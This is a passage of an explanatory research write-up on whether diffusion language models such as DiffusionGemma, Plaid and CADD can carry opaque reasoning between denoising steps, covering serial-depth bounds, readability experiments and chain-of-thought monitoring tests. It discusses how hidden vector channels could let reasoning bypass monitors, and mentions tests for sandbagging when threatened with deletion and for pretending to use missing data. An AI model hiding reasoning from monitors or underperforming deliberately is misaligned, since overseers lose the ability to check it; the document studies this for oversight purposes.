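Even when every token survives, a finished text doesn't record which parts the model wrote first. In another of Engels and colleagues' examples, DiffusionGemma wrote 9 as its answer, filled in the reasoning below it, and then corrected the answer to 8. Someone reading from top to bottom would see the answer before its justification and might suspect that the model made up the reasons afterwards, even though it corrected the answer after writing them. Follow-up work on the same model found cases where it settled on its answer before writing the explanation. The finished texts can look the same in both cases, but the explanation could have shaped the answer only in the first.

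An autoregressive model can also give an answer first and justify it later, but the order of its text shows this, because each token can depend only on the ones before it. In a diffusion model, you have to look at the order of the denoising steps instead. This is true even if the sampler never replaces tokens, since LLaDA can fill in an answer at the bottom of the canvas on its second step and the argument above it over the next hundred.

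The cap helps somewhat in these cases if someone has saved the trajectory. If a token-only model commits its answer in step 2 and never changes it, the longest calculation behind that answer is two forward passes, with only the tokens and masks of one canvas passed between them. Any explanation that appeared later played no part in producing the answer. When the answer is committed after the explanation, that is weaker evidence that the explanation contributed. An answer committed in step 100 may have been the network's top prediction since step 1, but with too little confidence for the sampler to write it to the canvas. To check, developers can log the network's top prediction for the answer's position at every step. The network already computes this prediction, but the sampler discards it.

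How far the writing order can depart from left to right also depends on the model's design. DiffusionGemma writes long answers one 256-token canvas at a time, and each finished canvas becomes part of the prompt for the next, so later reasoning can't change an answer in an earlier canvas. Svete and Sabharwal also mention evidence that masked models that commit their most confident tokens first tend to write roughly from left to right. Both reduce the problem, but a 256-token canvas can hold a short argument and its conclusion, and the model could write either one first.

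### Readable canvases with unexplained steps between them

A monitor with a full trajectory can see every intermediate result and still not know how the model got from one to the next, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution about their own measure. Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, where people understand the snapshots of a model's computation, from algorithmic transparency, where people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

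They consider the second harder to achieve for diffusion models than for autoregressive ones, because every token on the canvas can change at every step. A model could therefore spread an algorithm over many positions, with later positions influencing earlier ones and each token holding only a small part of the working. The card problem is a mild example. Its second canvas would list hundreds of card orders, each clear on its own, but a reader who didn't know that the model was merging neighbouring pairs would struggle to tell what any of them was for. In a chain of thought that tracks the same cards one shuffle at a time, each line usually follows from the one above.

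This difficulty may be why Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models will reason less legibly, though they report no experiment on it. Engels and colleagues have since found that monitors do about as well with DiffusionGemma's output as with Gemma 4's, its autoregressive counterpart, which is evidence against the suspicion for at least one model.

Sheffield and colleagues mention an optional cap on how much text one pass may produce, which is meant to address the gap between snapshots. For diffusion models, a sensible cap would count only the tokens that reach the next step, because LLaDA predicts every empty position in each pass but may commit only eight tokens. By that count, LLaDA stays well within a sentence per pass. DiffusionGemma can change all 256 tokens of its canvas at once, which puts it between the single sentence that Sheffield and colleagues think is fine and the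 10,000 tokens that they don't.

A strict limit would also remove much of diffusion's appeal. At 20 tokens per pass, writing the 1,023 merged shuffles in the card problem would take at least 52 passes instead of ten. The limit would not change the opaque serial depth, but each pass would add only about a sentence for a monitor to check.

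## What happens to the limit when vectors pass between steps

The limit of one forward pass holds only if all information passes between denoising steps through the tokens on the canvas. Many diffusion language models are designed with a dense channel, which passes continuous vectors between steps alongside the tokens or instead of them, so the limit does not hold for these models. Sheffield and colleagues say that most recent language diffusion models have such a channel.

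Developers add dense channels to keep information that a token-only sampler discards. In the earlier example, the second pass had no record that "Paris" and "Lyon" were the leading candidates. *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling* (Zheng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss an "information void". A vector between the two cities' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network) would preserve both candidates.

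### How a vector joins two passes

Write sₜ for the vectors that step t hands on, and h for the rule that makes them from the network's output. The loop then has two lines:

xₜ = g( f(p, xₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁), xₜ₋₁ )

sₜ = h( f(p, xₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) )

A path can run from the first layer of the network in step 1 to the last layer, then through h into s₁ and on to the first layer of step 2. It can continue this way to the end of the generation without passing through a canvas. If the network has depth D and the rule h has depth d, the path is about T × (D + d) long after T steps. Marking every canvas as readable doesn't shorten the path, because it bypasses them. A generation of 1,000 steps now has 100 times the opaque serial depth of one with ten.

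This result holds for a channel of any size, since a single unreadable number per step would be enough to join the passes into one long path. A small channel does limit how much information a later pass can get from an earlier one. The depth of the path is also only what the architecture allows. If each pass just sharpens the previous pass's guess, the model isn't using the path for a long calculation.

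### Noisy embeddings in place of tokens

Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, describe Plaid, a model with no tokens between the prompt and the finished text. Plaid represents each token by an embedding of just 16 numbers. Every position starts as random noise, and at each step the network returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler uses these probabilities to average the token embeddings, which gives a predicted embedding ê at each position. It then moves from the current state z to a less noisy one:

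new z = a × z + b × ê + fresh noise

The weights a and b depend only on the noise levels of the two states. The noise shrinks from step to step, and the sampler picks the most probable token for each position only at the end.

Plaid's opaque serial depth is therefore the total depth of all its passes, as in the earlier estimate for a LLaDA with unreadable vectors. Plaid passes only 16 numbers per position between steps, compared with the 4,096 inside LLaDA, and fresh noise makes them less precise, but computation can still continue through them from one pass to the next. A monitor could round each state to the nearest tokens, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the states in such models often don't correspond to valid tokens until the final step.

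Gulrajani and Hashimoto originally found that Plaid needed 64 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Plaid with a more modern network and found that it needed 20 times as much. Under the same conditions, MDLM, a token-only masked model, needed 14 times as much, and Duo, which starts from random tokens, needed 22 times as much. The models were small and were tested on predicting ordinary text, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning. But they remove one reason to expect developers to avoid Plaid's design.

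Using fewer steps reduces the model's opaque serial depth. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) compresses a Plaid-type model so that it can write code in a few steps or even one. The one-step version has no later step to pass vectors to, so its opaque serial depth is again that of one forward pass.

### Vectors beside the tokens

Zheng and colleagues' CADD keeps LLaDA's masks and adds a vector at each position. Generation starts with every position masked and every vector filled with noise. At each step, the network's input at each position is the sum of the vector and the embedding of the token or mask there. The sampler then commits tokens at randomly chosen positions, at a rate set in advance, and sets the vectors there to the plain embeddings of those tokens. At positions that stay masked, the vector moves towards the predicted embedding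 by the same kind of formula as in Plaid.

CADD's canvas looks like that of a token-only model, but the network can carry work forward in the vectors while the canvas stays the same. Zheng and colleagues generated texts of 1,024 tokens in up to 4,096 steps. Each position commits only once, so at least 3,072 steps of a 4,096-step run wrote no token. In LLaDA's setup, the next pass after such a step gets exactly the same input, whereas in CADD the vectors still change. This may partly explain why CADD kept improving between 1,024 and 4,096 steps while MDLM got slightly worse. Over that range, CADD's generative perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a separate language model, fell from 44.6 to 35.3.

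CADD also did better on code. Zheng and colleagues trained a version on the same 65 billion tokens as DiffuCoder, a masked model. It solved 72.0% of the Python problems in HumanEval, while DiffuCoder solved 67.1%. CADD needed no extra parameters and generated text about as fast as MDLM.

The information the vectors can carry depends on a sampler setting. Under the "soft" option, the predicted embedding is an average over the whole vocabulary, as in Plaid. Under the "hard" option, which Zheng and colleagues used for their main experiments, it is the embedding of the single most probable token. Under the hard option, the network affects the next step only through the tokens it chooses, either as committed tokens or as guesses at masked positions. The vector is a running sum of the embeddings of past guesses, plus noise that the network doesn't control, so a developer who saved the guesses and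 the noise could rebuild every vector exactly.

If those guesses count as readable, CADD with the hard option has an opaque serial depth of little more than one forward pass, even though vectors pass between its steps. With the soft option, the path never narrows to a token. Passing vectors between steps therefore removes the limit only if something other than readable tokens determines those vectors. Redwood's rules, discussed below, are stricter than this.

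### Self-conditioning

Plaid has another dense channel besides its noisy state, called self-conditioning. *Analog Bits* (Chen, Zhang and Hinton, 2022) introduced this technique, which feeds a diffusion model's previous estimate of the finished data back in as an extra input. Developers can add it to almost any diffusion model, including one whose canvas holds only tokens.

Self-conditioning adds almost no computation during generation, because the sampler reuses an estimate the previous step already made. Its benefits are moderate but consistent. In the small Plaid models that Gulrajani and Hashimoto compared at equal compute, removing self-conditioning raised the loss from 3.89 to 3.98. Yang and colleagues found that self-conditioning cut the compute gap with autoregressive models from 27 times to 20 times.

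During training, Gulrajani and Hashimoto gave the network a blank in place of the earlier estimate for three quarters of the examples. For the rest, they ran the network once to produce an estimate and again with that estimate as input, blocking gradients from the second run to the first. Training therefore never chained more than two runs, though generation chains as many as there are steps.

The blocked gradients matter for readability because this training rewards the network only for making its estimate a good guess at the text, not for adding extra information for a later pass to use. As with the canvases, that could change if developers scored the results of many steps together, for instance in reinforcement learning.

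### DiffusionGemma's loop

DiffusionGemma uses self-conditioning on a 256-token canvas. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* lists it among the features that let the model correct errors. *DiffusionGemma* (2026), a post from the makers of vLLM, which is software for running language models, says self-conditioning makes the denoising loop more stable and helps it settle faster. Engels and colleagues describe the loop in detail.

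Before the loop starts, the network runs over the prompt once and stores its activations, which stay fixed while it works on the canvas. The sampler fills the canvas with random tokens. It also creates a matrix S of zeros, with one row per position, each as wide as the network's token embeddings. Each step then goes as follows.

1. The model passes S through a gated layer, a small network in which one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through. It adds the result to the embeddings of the tokens on the canvas.
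2. The sum goes through the whole network, where every position can draw on every other position and on the stored prompt. The network returns logits, which are raw scores for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. The sampler divides the logits by a temperature between 0.8 and 0.4 that depends on the step. Dividing by a number below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so likely tokens become more likely. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
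4. The sampler multiplies those probabilities by the embedding table, which gives the next S = softmax(logits / temperature) × embedding table. Each row is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by how probable each token is at that position.
5. The sampler draws a candidate token for each position from the same probabilities. It keeps the candidates it is most certain of and replaces the rest with new random tokens.

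The sampler accepts a position if the entropies of all the more certain positions add up to a total within a budget of 0.1. Suppose five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 1.20. The first three add up to 0.09, so the sampler also accepts the fourth, even though it is fairly uncertain. The first four add up to 0.49, so the fifth gets a random token. The sampler starts this selection from scratch at every step.

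The loop stops when the top prediction at each position has stayed the same for a couple of steps and the average entropy is low, or after 48 steps. According to vLLM, the model then outputs its top predictions rather than the last noisy canvas.

At an uncertain position, the canvas and S contain different things. If the probabilities after the temperature adjustment are 0.4 for "Paris" and 0.35 for "Lyon", the entropy is far above 0.1 and the sampler will usually put a random token on the canvas, perhaps "bicycle". The matching row of S is 0.4 times the embedding of "Paris" plus 0.35 times the embedding of "Lyon", plus small amounts of the other tokens' embeddings. The next pass receives both the canvas and S, but someone who reads only the canvases sees "bicycle" and neither city.

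Each row of S has to be an average of token embeddings, so the network can't put just any vector there. But an average over a large vocabulary can still take a huge number of values, and a person can't read it directly. An investigator with the saved canvases can recompute S by rerunning the network, apart from small rounding differences, because S starts at zero and depends only on the prompt, the previous canvas and the previous S.

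### The depth figures for DiffusionGemma

The bound of 23,571 given earlier for DiffusionGemma assumes that the vectors in S are readable, so the longest opaque path runs through one step. If the vectors are opaque, the path runs through all 48 steps. Engels and colleagues calculated the bound for both cases with a context of 256,000 tokens. The table's rows for 12 and 16 steps were calculated from the published totals and don't appear in their paper.

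| Model and assumption | Steps in the longest opaque path | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Not applicable | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 1 | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors opaque (arithmetic) | 12 | 160,356 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors opaque (arithmetic) | 16 | 210,096 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors opaque | 48 | 608,016 | 28.6 |

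Going from one step to 48 adds 608,016 − 23,571 = 584,445 to the opaque serial depth, an average of 12,435 for each of the 47 extra steps. If each extra step adds the same amount, the depth for T steps is 23,571 + 12,435 × (T − 1). At the usual 12 to 16 steps, the depth is about eight to ten times that of Gemma. Engels and colleagues estimate this depth at about a third of the 48-step figure, which matches the upper end of the range.

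These multiples may be too low. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The calculator counts the work of sorting tokens by sub-network and undoing the sort, though Engels and colleagues say this doesn't really add to the depth. The sort is deeper when there are more tokens, so it probably inflates the calculated depth of a pass over 256,000 tokens much more than that of a pass over a canvas of 256. This would help explain why an extra step adds only 12,435 while a full pass of Gemma has a calculated depth of 21,235. It may also partly explain why the larger Gemma 4 31B comes out at only 13,750. Without the sort, 48 opaque steps would probably come closer to 48 times Gemma's depth, in line with the asymptotic result of roughly T times that Engels and colleagues derive by hand.

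Even an eightfold increase in depth is large compared with ordinary changes between models. Sheffield and colleagues say that doubling the depth would equal years of scaling under the current approach, in which models reason in written tokens.

DiffusionGemma does far less serial computation in total than Gemma to write the same text. For 256 tokens, Gemma runs 256 passes in a row at 21,235 operations each, or about 5.4 million operations, while DiffusionGemma needs about 210,000 for 16 steps. But Gemma produces a readable token after every pass, whereas all 16 of DiffusionGemma's passes form a single unbroken stretch if S is opaque.

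The canvas size also limits that stretch. The self-conditioning vectors don't carry over from one finished canvas to the next, so a reply of four canvases has the same maximum opaque depth as a reply of one. A canvas of several thousand tokens could raise that maximum, since it could fit a whole chain of reasoning into one loop and might need more steps.

### Why Redwood counts these models as deep

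Sheffield and colleagues classify Plaid, CADD and DiffusionGemma as high-depth models. They count a state as readable only if all it contains is tokens that got their meaning in pre-training. DiffusionGemma's S fails this condition because it can hold a blend of "Paris" and "Lyon", which isn't a token and is unlike anything in ordinary text. The tokens on DiffusionGemma's canvas don't lower its serial depth, because serial depth is measured along the longest opaque path and the path through S bypasses them.

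Choosing a token before making the blend doesn't help either, because Redwood's checklist also rules out adding up the vectors of several sampled tokens. In a footnote, Sheffield and colleagues extend this to a sum that happens to match the embedding of a real token. In ordinary text, a token means that a particular word comes next, while the same embedding produced by a sum represents a combination of plausible words. By this reasoning, CADD is also deep with the hard option, even though a developer could rebuild each of its vectors from a list of tokens.

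The classification is settled before training, so nothing that an experiment finds in the vectors can change it. Researchers can only find out after training whether people can read a model's vectors. Engels and colleagues tested this on DiffusionGemma and found that the model performs about as well when S contains only its few most probable tokens. Sheffield and colleagues reply that such work is worthwhile but unlikely to fully replace chain of thought. They also predict that it will work less well on larger models, though they give no experiment to support this. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on DiffusionGemma's architecture and training, and that a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the vectors in future models much harder to read.

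DiffusionGemma's architecture permits a depth of 28.6 over a full 48 steps, and that figure will apply to any later model with the same architecture, however its developers train it. The depth of 1.1 applies only to a model whose vectors researchers have examined and found readable, and further training could make it out of date.

A drawback of Redwood's rule is that it puts very different designs in one class. COCONUT, a Meta design that feeds a model's hidden vectors back into its first layer, trains those vectors to be useful to later passes by sending gradients back through them. Plaid blocks such gradients, and CADD's training covers one step at a time, so neither is pushed as directly to develop a private code. Sheffield and colleagues discuss an alternative rule that would count any state as readable if no gradients passed through it in training. Plaid and CADD would probably count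 as shallow under that rule. Sheffield and colleagues think the gradient test is a useful part of a definition but shouldn't be all of it, partly because developers might find other ways to update a model's weights. DiffusionGemma's result on the gradient test would depend on whether Google let gradients flow from one denoising step back into the vectors of the step before.

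## Whether the vectors can be read as words: the DiffusionGemma experiments

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 if people can read S, the matrix that carries the network's previous predictions into the next step, and 28.6 times if they can't. Readability is easier to test for S than for most hidden vectors because each row of S is a sum of token embeddings weighted by the network's own probabilities. A developer who logs those probabilities has all the information in the row.

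The log is too long for anyone to follow. It has a probability for each of 262,144 tokens at each of 256 positions, or about 67 million numbers per step. A pattern among thousands of tiny probabilities could also carry information that no single word conveys. Google DeepMind's claim that S is readable therefore depends on the findings that the network works just as well when S contains only a short list of probable words, and that those words mean roughly what a reader would expect.

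### Cutting each vector down to a few words

To test the first point, Engels and colleagues replaced S with a reduced version at every step and position. In one set of runs they kept only the k most probable tokens at each position, and in another only the tokens above a probability threshold p. They left the probabilities of the kept tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

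Suppose the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40, "Lyon" 0.35 and "Marseille" 0.05, and thousands of other tokens share the last 0.20, none of them above 0.03. A threshold of 0.03 keeps the three cities and gives each of the other 262,141 tokens less than one part in a million. The new row is:

0.40 × Paris + 0.35 × Lyon + 0.05 × Marseille + 0.20 × (average of all other embeddings)

The last term is almost the same vector at every position, so the cut destroys any pattern among the small probabilities.

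Engels and colleagues compared the reduced model with the original on two coding benchmarks (Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench), math competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The reduced model matched the original's scores when it kept either the top eight tokens or every token above 0.03, but harsher cuts lowered the scores. Engels and colleagues note that the even filler is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the experiment may exaggerate the damage from cuts.

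After the cut, eight tokens at 18 bits each can still carry 144 bits per position, eight times as much as the token on the canvas, and their probabilities can add more. A later pass could in principle respond to the difference between probabilities of 0.40 and 0.41, which someone reading only the words would miss. Developers could test whether it does by rounding the probabilities before passing them on.

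A bigger limitation is that Engels and colleagues left DiffusionGemma's thinking mode on, so the model could write out its reasoning during these tests. The scores show that it doesn't need the fine detail of S when it can do this, but the tests didn't measure what it could do with S without writing.

Average scores also can't rule out rare uses of the vectors. If the discarded detail mattered on one problem in a hundred, the cut would lower the score by at most one point. On a 200-question test where the model gets about half the answers right, chance typically moves the score by three or four points.

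### What the surviving words are

Even if a short list is enough for the network, the words on it could be a private code. To check, Engels and colleagues generated answers to 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each answer had up to 1,024 tokens, and the model ran all 48 steps on every canvas. At each step they collected the tokens that a cut would keep and put each one into the first category that fitted:

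- the token that ended up at the same position in the final text
- a token that ended up within ten positions of it
- a token similar in meaning to the final one, defined as one of its 50 nearest neighbours among the embeddings of a larger Gemma model
- a token similar in meaning to one of the nearby final tokens
- anything else, which they counted as uninterpretable.

More than 85% of tokens above 0.03 fell into the first four categories, even at the earliest steps. The early steps matter most because the model normally stops after about 12 steps, and by the later steps of a 48-step run the text has mostly settled. So the vectors mainly carry guesses at the text, including words whose exact place the network hasn't fixed yet.

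The top-eight lists looked worse, especially at late steps, when the network is often almost certain of one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that these leftover tokens carry hidden reasoning. But the 0.03 threshold removes most of them and the benchmark scores hold up, so the model evidently didn't need them for those tests.

The categories are fairly generous. A window of 21 positions, with 50 neighbours for each final token, covers at most about 1,000 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a token picked at random would rarely match. But commas and words like "the" appear in nearly every stretch of 21 tokens and would often match by luck. A useful control would be to compare each list with the final text of an unrelated answer and count the tokens that still match.

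The uninterpretable 15% may also be more interesting than its size suggests. If one token at each position passes the threshold, 15% is 38 tokens per step. Some of these could be readable words that help the model work something out and then disappear, like the digit it replaced with "Gold", and others could be noise. The categories don't distinguish the two, because they only measure how close a token is to the final text.

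### Lists that show the words but not the sentences

A list for each position also loses the connections between positions. Engels and colleagues found an example in the question about square numbers between 400 and 800. At the third step, the network's predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the answer, one with a single-digit count and one with a two-digit count, most likely 12, which pushed all the later words one position to the right. By the fourth step, the predictions had settled on the single-digit version.

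Someone reading the lists at the third step would see two candidates at many positions, but the lists don't show which candidates belong together. Two candidates at each of 20 positions allow about a million combinations, and only two of those are the network's candidate sentences. In this case a reader can guess the pairing, because one version is the other shifted by one position. Two different plans written in similar words would be harder to separate.

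Engels and colleagues call this sequence smearing and compare it to beam search, a method that keeps several candidate texts and later picks one. They found it somewhat concerning, although in their examples the model used it only to settle spacing. They looked for cases where the network held two sequences with quite different meanings at once, but found no convincing evidence.

They also found a simpler version of the effect, in which the network spreads a single word over several neighbouring positions. When they asked for a function that checks whether brackets balance, "bracket" appeared as a candidate across a large part of the function's description before the wording settled. The effect disappeared when they asked for a Collatz sequence, in which each number depends on the one before, because the network couldn't guess more than one number ahead. This is some evidence, from only one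 task, that the vectors weren't carrying a long calculation forward.

### Restoring performance with a single word

In August 2026, other researchers repeated the cuts and found that when they kept fewer words, the model often repeated one token until it ran out of steps, without reaching an answer. They suspected that the sampler was the cause, so they raised the maximum number of steps from 48 to 96 and the temperature range from 0.8–0.4 to 1.0–0.5. They also lowered the entropy budget from 0.1 to 0.02, which made the sampler accept fewer uncertain tokens at each step. Most of the loops disappeared, and the model then did well with only the most probable word at each position.

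With one word per position, S becomes something like a second canvas of 256 tokens that a person can read alongside the first. If the network receives nothing else except perhaps each word's probability, S has very little room for a hidden calculation. Google DeepMind estimates that the longest opaque path then runs through about one forward pass. Redwood's rules might still exclude this setup, because they forbid adding token vectors together and the model adds each row of S to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

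The researchers conclude that the sampler caused most of the earlier drop in scores, because the gentler settings and extra steps largely prevented the loops. The loops themselves also fit this conclusion. Losing important intermediate results should lead to wrong answers, but this model got stuck repeating itself, which looks more like a response to inputs unlike those in its training.

The extra steps could have another explanation, though. A model that passes less information between steps might need more steps to do the same work, as in the 12-stage calculation, where each pass had to start from what the previous one had written down. If so, the full vectors carried useful information, and the longer run made up for its loss with more canvases. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to hold the number of steps at 48 and change only the temperature and the entropy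 budget.

Either way, developers could leave the cut in place when they deploy the model. Rare uses of the vectors would then be much less of a worry, because the discarded information never reaches the next step, and the benchmarks would only need to measure how much ability the model loses. The drawback is slower generation. Google built DiffusionGemma to be fast, and *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives an average of about 12 steps per canvas. A sampler that needs many more steps would lose much of that speed advantage.

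### Cases where the mixture did some work

The same researchers looked for tasks in which the less probable words in S affected the result. They asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter between A and W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model usually chose G and J. Partway through the denoising, they raised the probability of another first letter, always keeping it less probable than G. When they did this with H, the second letter changed from J to K one step later, although G was still the most probable first letter.

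Adding other letters also mostly raised the letter three places after each one. When the researchers added several letters at once, the matching answers all rose together more often than expected by chance. The network was shifting several candidate letters in parallel within a single pass.

A shift is an especially easy operation to do on a mixture. Picture the 26 letters spaced evenly round a circle, as on a clock face. Moving three letters on is then the same rotation R for every letter, and rotating a blend gives the blend of the rotated letters:

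R(0.6 × G + 0.4 × H) = 0.6 × J + 0.4 × K

Multiplying a letter's number by three doesn't work this way, because each letter has to turn by a different angle. The researchers tried multiplication and absolute value and found no significant effect for either. They also couldn't easily find other tasks that behaved like the shift.

However, DiffusionGemma's failure on multiplication shouldn't reassure anyone about other models, because nothing in the architecture prevents a network from storing a separate answer for each letter and adding up the answers in proportion to the weights. This could work for any function of a letter, though DiffusionGemma apparently doesn't do it for multiplication.

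In the letter experiment, the researchers put the extra candidates into S themselves, so the result shows what the network can do with a mixture but not that the network does this unprompted. They looked for a natural example and found one when they asked for a palindrome made of whole words. For the first few steps, the canvas held a phrase about falling leaves. The words of "All for one and one for all" began with almost no probability, gained weight in S from step to step, and eventually took over the canvas. The researchers could prevent the switch by deleting the probability of those words from S after a certain step.

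So a candidate that the canvas didn't yet show determined the final text. This comes close to the case Engels and colleagues had looked for, in which the same vectors encode two sentences with different meanings. A monitor reading only the canvases would have seen the leaves and then a sudden change. One that also received the top few words at each position would probably have detected the second phrase before it appeared.

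These experiments show that the model uses S, but neither shows a long hidden calculation. In the letter task, a single pass turned a mixture of inputs into a mixture of outputs, which is parallel computation with only one serial step. The palindrome took several steps, but over those steps the network gradually shifted probability from one well-known kind of phrase to another. To use the extra serial depth that S permits, a model would have to compute an intermediate result in one pass, store it in S without showing it as a likely word, build on it in the next pass, and repeat this many times. Nobody has reported DiffusionGemma doing that.

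### How well monitors do with the finished text

Engels and colleagues also asked whether a monitor learns as much from DiffusionGemma's answers as from Gemma 4's. They used the public part of an existing suite of monitorability tests. In some tests, an experimenter adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, checks whether the hint changes the model's answer, and then asks a monitor to detect this from the response. In others, every solution to a problem must use one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for one of them. In another, the experimenter removes the chart from a question about it and checks whether the model pretends to have used it.

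The two models scored about the same. This is the best direct evidence that DiffusionGemma's reasoning is no harder to follow than the other model's, but the evidence is incomplete.

- Engels and colleagues could compare the models on only six of the twelve datasets. On five of the others, at least one model hardly reacted to the experimenter's change. On the chart questions, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to catch.
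- The six missing datasets include the chart test and one that checks whether a model deliberately answers badly when threatened with deletion. These are the two closest to deception.
- DiffusionGemma's answers ran over many canvases, and the model reasons in order from one canvas to the next, much as Gemma does from token to token. A test in which all the reasoning fits into one canvas might give a different result.
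- DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma on every test. Earlier research found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so this probably lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. Engels and colleagues couldn't correct for it because neither model lets a developer set the length of its thinking.

The monitor received only the chain of thought and the answer, with nothing from S, so the comparison supports DiffusionGemma's written reasoning but gives little evidence about whether its vectors are readable. Engels and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes reasons in ways that don't appear in the text.

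The August experiments give some reason to think the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, at least on harder problems. The researchers replaced part of the explanation on the canvas with random tokens at every step and counted how often the answer changed. Answers to harder problems changed more often and settled later in the denoising. On easy problems, the model tended to settle the answer first and fill in the explanation afterwards. This pattern is fairly good for monitoring, since a monitor mostly needs the explanation on hard problems, but it comes from a small set of puzzles and arithmetic tasks.

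Giving the monitor the words from S as well could make DiffusionGemma easier to oversee than an ordinary autoregressive model like Gemma, because a monitor never sees the candidates Gemma rejects. But the monitor would have to read eight more words at each of 256 positions over 12 steps, or 24,576 words, which is 96 times as many as the canvas holds. Keeping only words above 0.03 and dropping those that match the final text would greatly shorten the list. Engels and colleagues suggest a filter like this but haven't tested it.

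### Redwood's doubt about larger models

Sheffield and colleagues predict that reading a model's internals will work less well as models grow. The published tests on DiffusionGemma can't settle this, because they all concern one model of one size.

The prediction has a plausible mechanism. Engels and colleagues note that larger autoregressive models do more reasoning in a single forward pass, such as combining two or three facts without writing anything down. If a larger diffusion model also did more in each pass, the words in S would record fewer of its intermediate results. Each list might still be readable, but a monitor would have to infer more of the reasoning between one list and the next.

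Sheffield and colleagues raise a different problem with a thought experiment. A natural language autoencoder translates a network's activations into text and then rebuilds the activations from the text. Suppose a developer put one between every two passes of a model, so that only text went from pass to pass. If the text were long enough to rebuild the activations almost perfectly, the model would do exactly what it did with raw vectors, and the text could be an arbitrary code made of English words. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count such a model as deep.

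The same reasoning applies in a weaker form to the top-eight cuts. The unchanged scores show that eight weighted words carry what the network needs, but a code that used those words would produce the same scores. The WildChat analysis is evidence against a code, because there would be no reason for a code to consist mostly of words from the finished sentence. The training that produced S also matters, because an autoencoder's training directly rewards text that preserves the activations, whereas the usual training for self-conditioning rewards a good guess at the text. The blocked gradients in Plaid's training are part of the standard recipe, according to *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026).

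Several features of DiffusionGemma make its vectors more likely to be readable, and a future model might lack them. S can only hold averages of token embeddings, which makes it easier to read as words. Google also made DiffusionGemma from a finished Gemma model, using fewer than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma had needed. The parts added for self-conditioning have only 7.8 million of the model's 25.2 billion parameters, so S feeds into layers that already handled token embeddings. The August researchers found that other tools also carried over from Gemma. Simple classifiers they had trained to recognise 56 concepts in Gemma's activations mostly still worked on DiffusionGemma's. They caution that the good results may not extend to models built differently.

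More reinforcement learning on outcomes, one of the changes that Engels and colleagues warn about, could also make the vectors harder to read. A reward for the final answer favours whatever vectors help the later steps, whether or not they resemble a guess at the text. DiffusionGemma has already had some of this training. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a second training stage that combined reinforcement learning with a method that teaches the model to finish in fewer steps. The vectors stayed readable through that stage, which is mildly encouraging, but it was short compared with the training Gemma had already received. Google could learn more by running the same cuts on saved copies of the model from before and after that stage.

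Redwood's classification and Google DeepMind's findings can both be right, since Sheffield and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy that developers should report alongside direct tests of monitorability. The disagreement is over how much a good test result on one model should count when deciding whether to build a larger model with the same kind of vectors.

### Experiments that could decide it

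The most informative experiment would compare versions of DiffusionGemma that differ only in what S carries, using hard serial problems that the model has to solve inside one canvas, with no room to write out its working. Logic circuits would make good problems because no general shortcut for evaluating them is known. The prompt would describe a randomly wired circuit in which each level of gates depends on the level before, and the model would have to reply with only the output. The experimenter could then add levels until the model fails.

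| Version | What S passes to the next step | What it would mean if this version solved circuits as deep as the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the probabilities | (the comparison point) |
| Eight words | The top eight words and their probabilities | The model keeps its useful results in words that a monitor can search |
| One word | The top word only | The vectors add little beyond a second canvas |
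| None | Zeros | The work fits in one pass or goes through the canvas |

All four versions should run for the same number of steps, so that extra steps can't make up for lost information. The experimenter should repeat the test at, say, 4, 12 and 48 steps. If the full version solved deeper circuits with more steps and the eight-word version didn't, the model would be carrying a calculation forward in parts of S that nobody can read as words. This would support treating the vectors as opaque. If no version improved with more steps, the model would not be using the extra serial depth on these problems.

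Two controls would make the answer more convincing. The first is to briefly retrain each version on its own kind of S before testing it, because the even filler and the zeros might confuse the network for reasons unrelated to the missing information. The second is to save every canvas and check for gate values before attributing success or failure to the vectors, because the model might write intermediate results on the canvas and then overwrite them.

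Engels and colleagues list several related tests as open problems, including tests on tasks that need a lot of serial reasoning, tests of monitorability within a single canvas, and a search for tasks on which the cuts fail. They also propose training DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising while hiding that reasoning from its final answer. This would test the word lists on the kind of hidden reasoning they are meant to catch, because the developers would know what the model was hiding and could check whether a monitor with the lists found it.

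Testing Redwood's prediction would require running the circuit experiment on diffusion models of several sizes, all trained the same way. The prediction would be supported if the gap between the full and eight-word versions widened with size, and weakened if the gap stayed near zero. Making the same comparison between models with little and a lot of reinforcement learning would show whether training on outcomes pushes calculations into the vectors.

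## Whether cached activations carry computation from step to step

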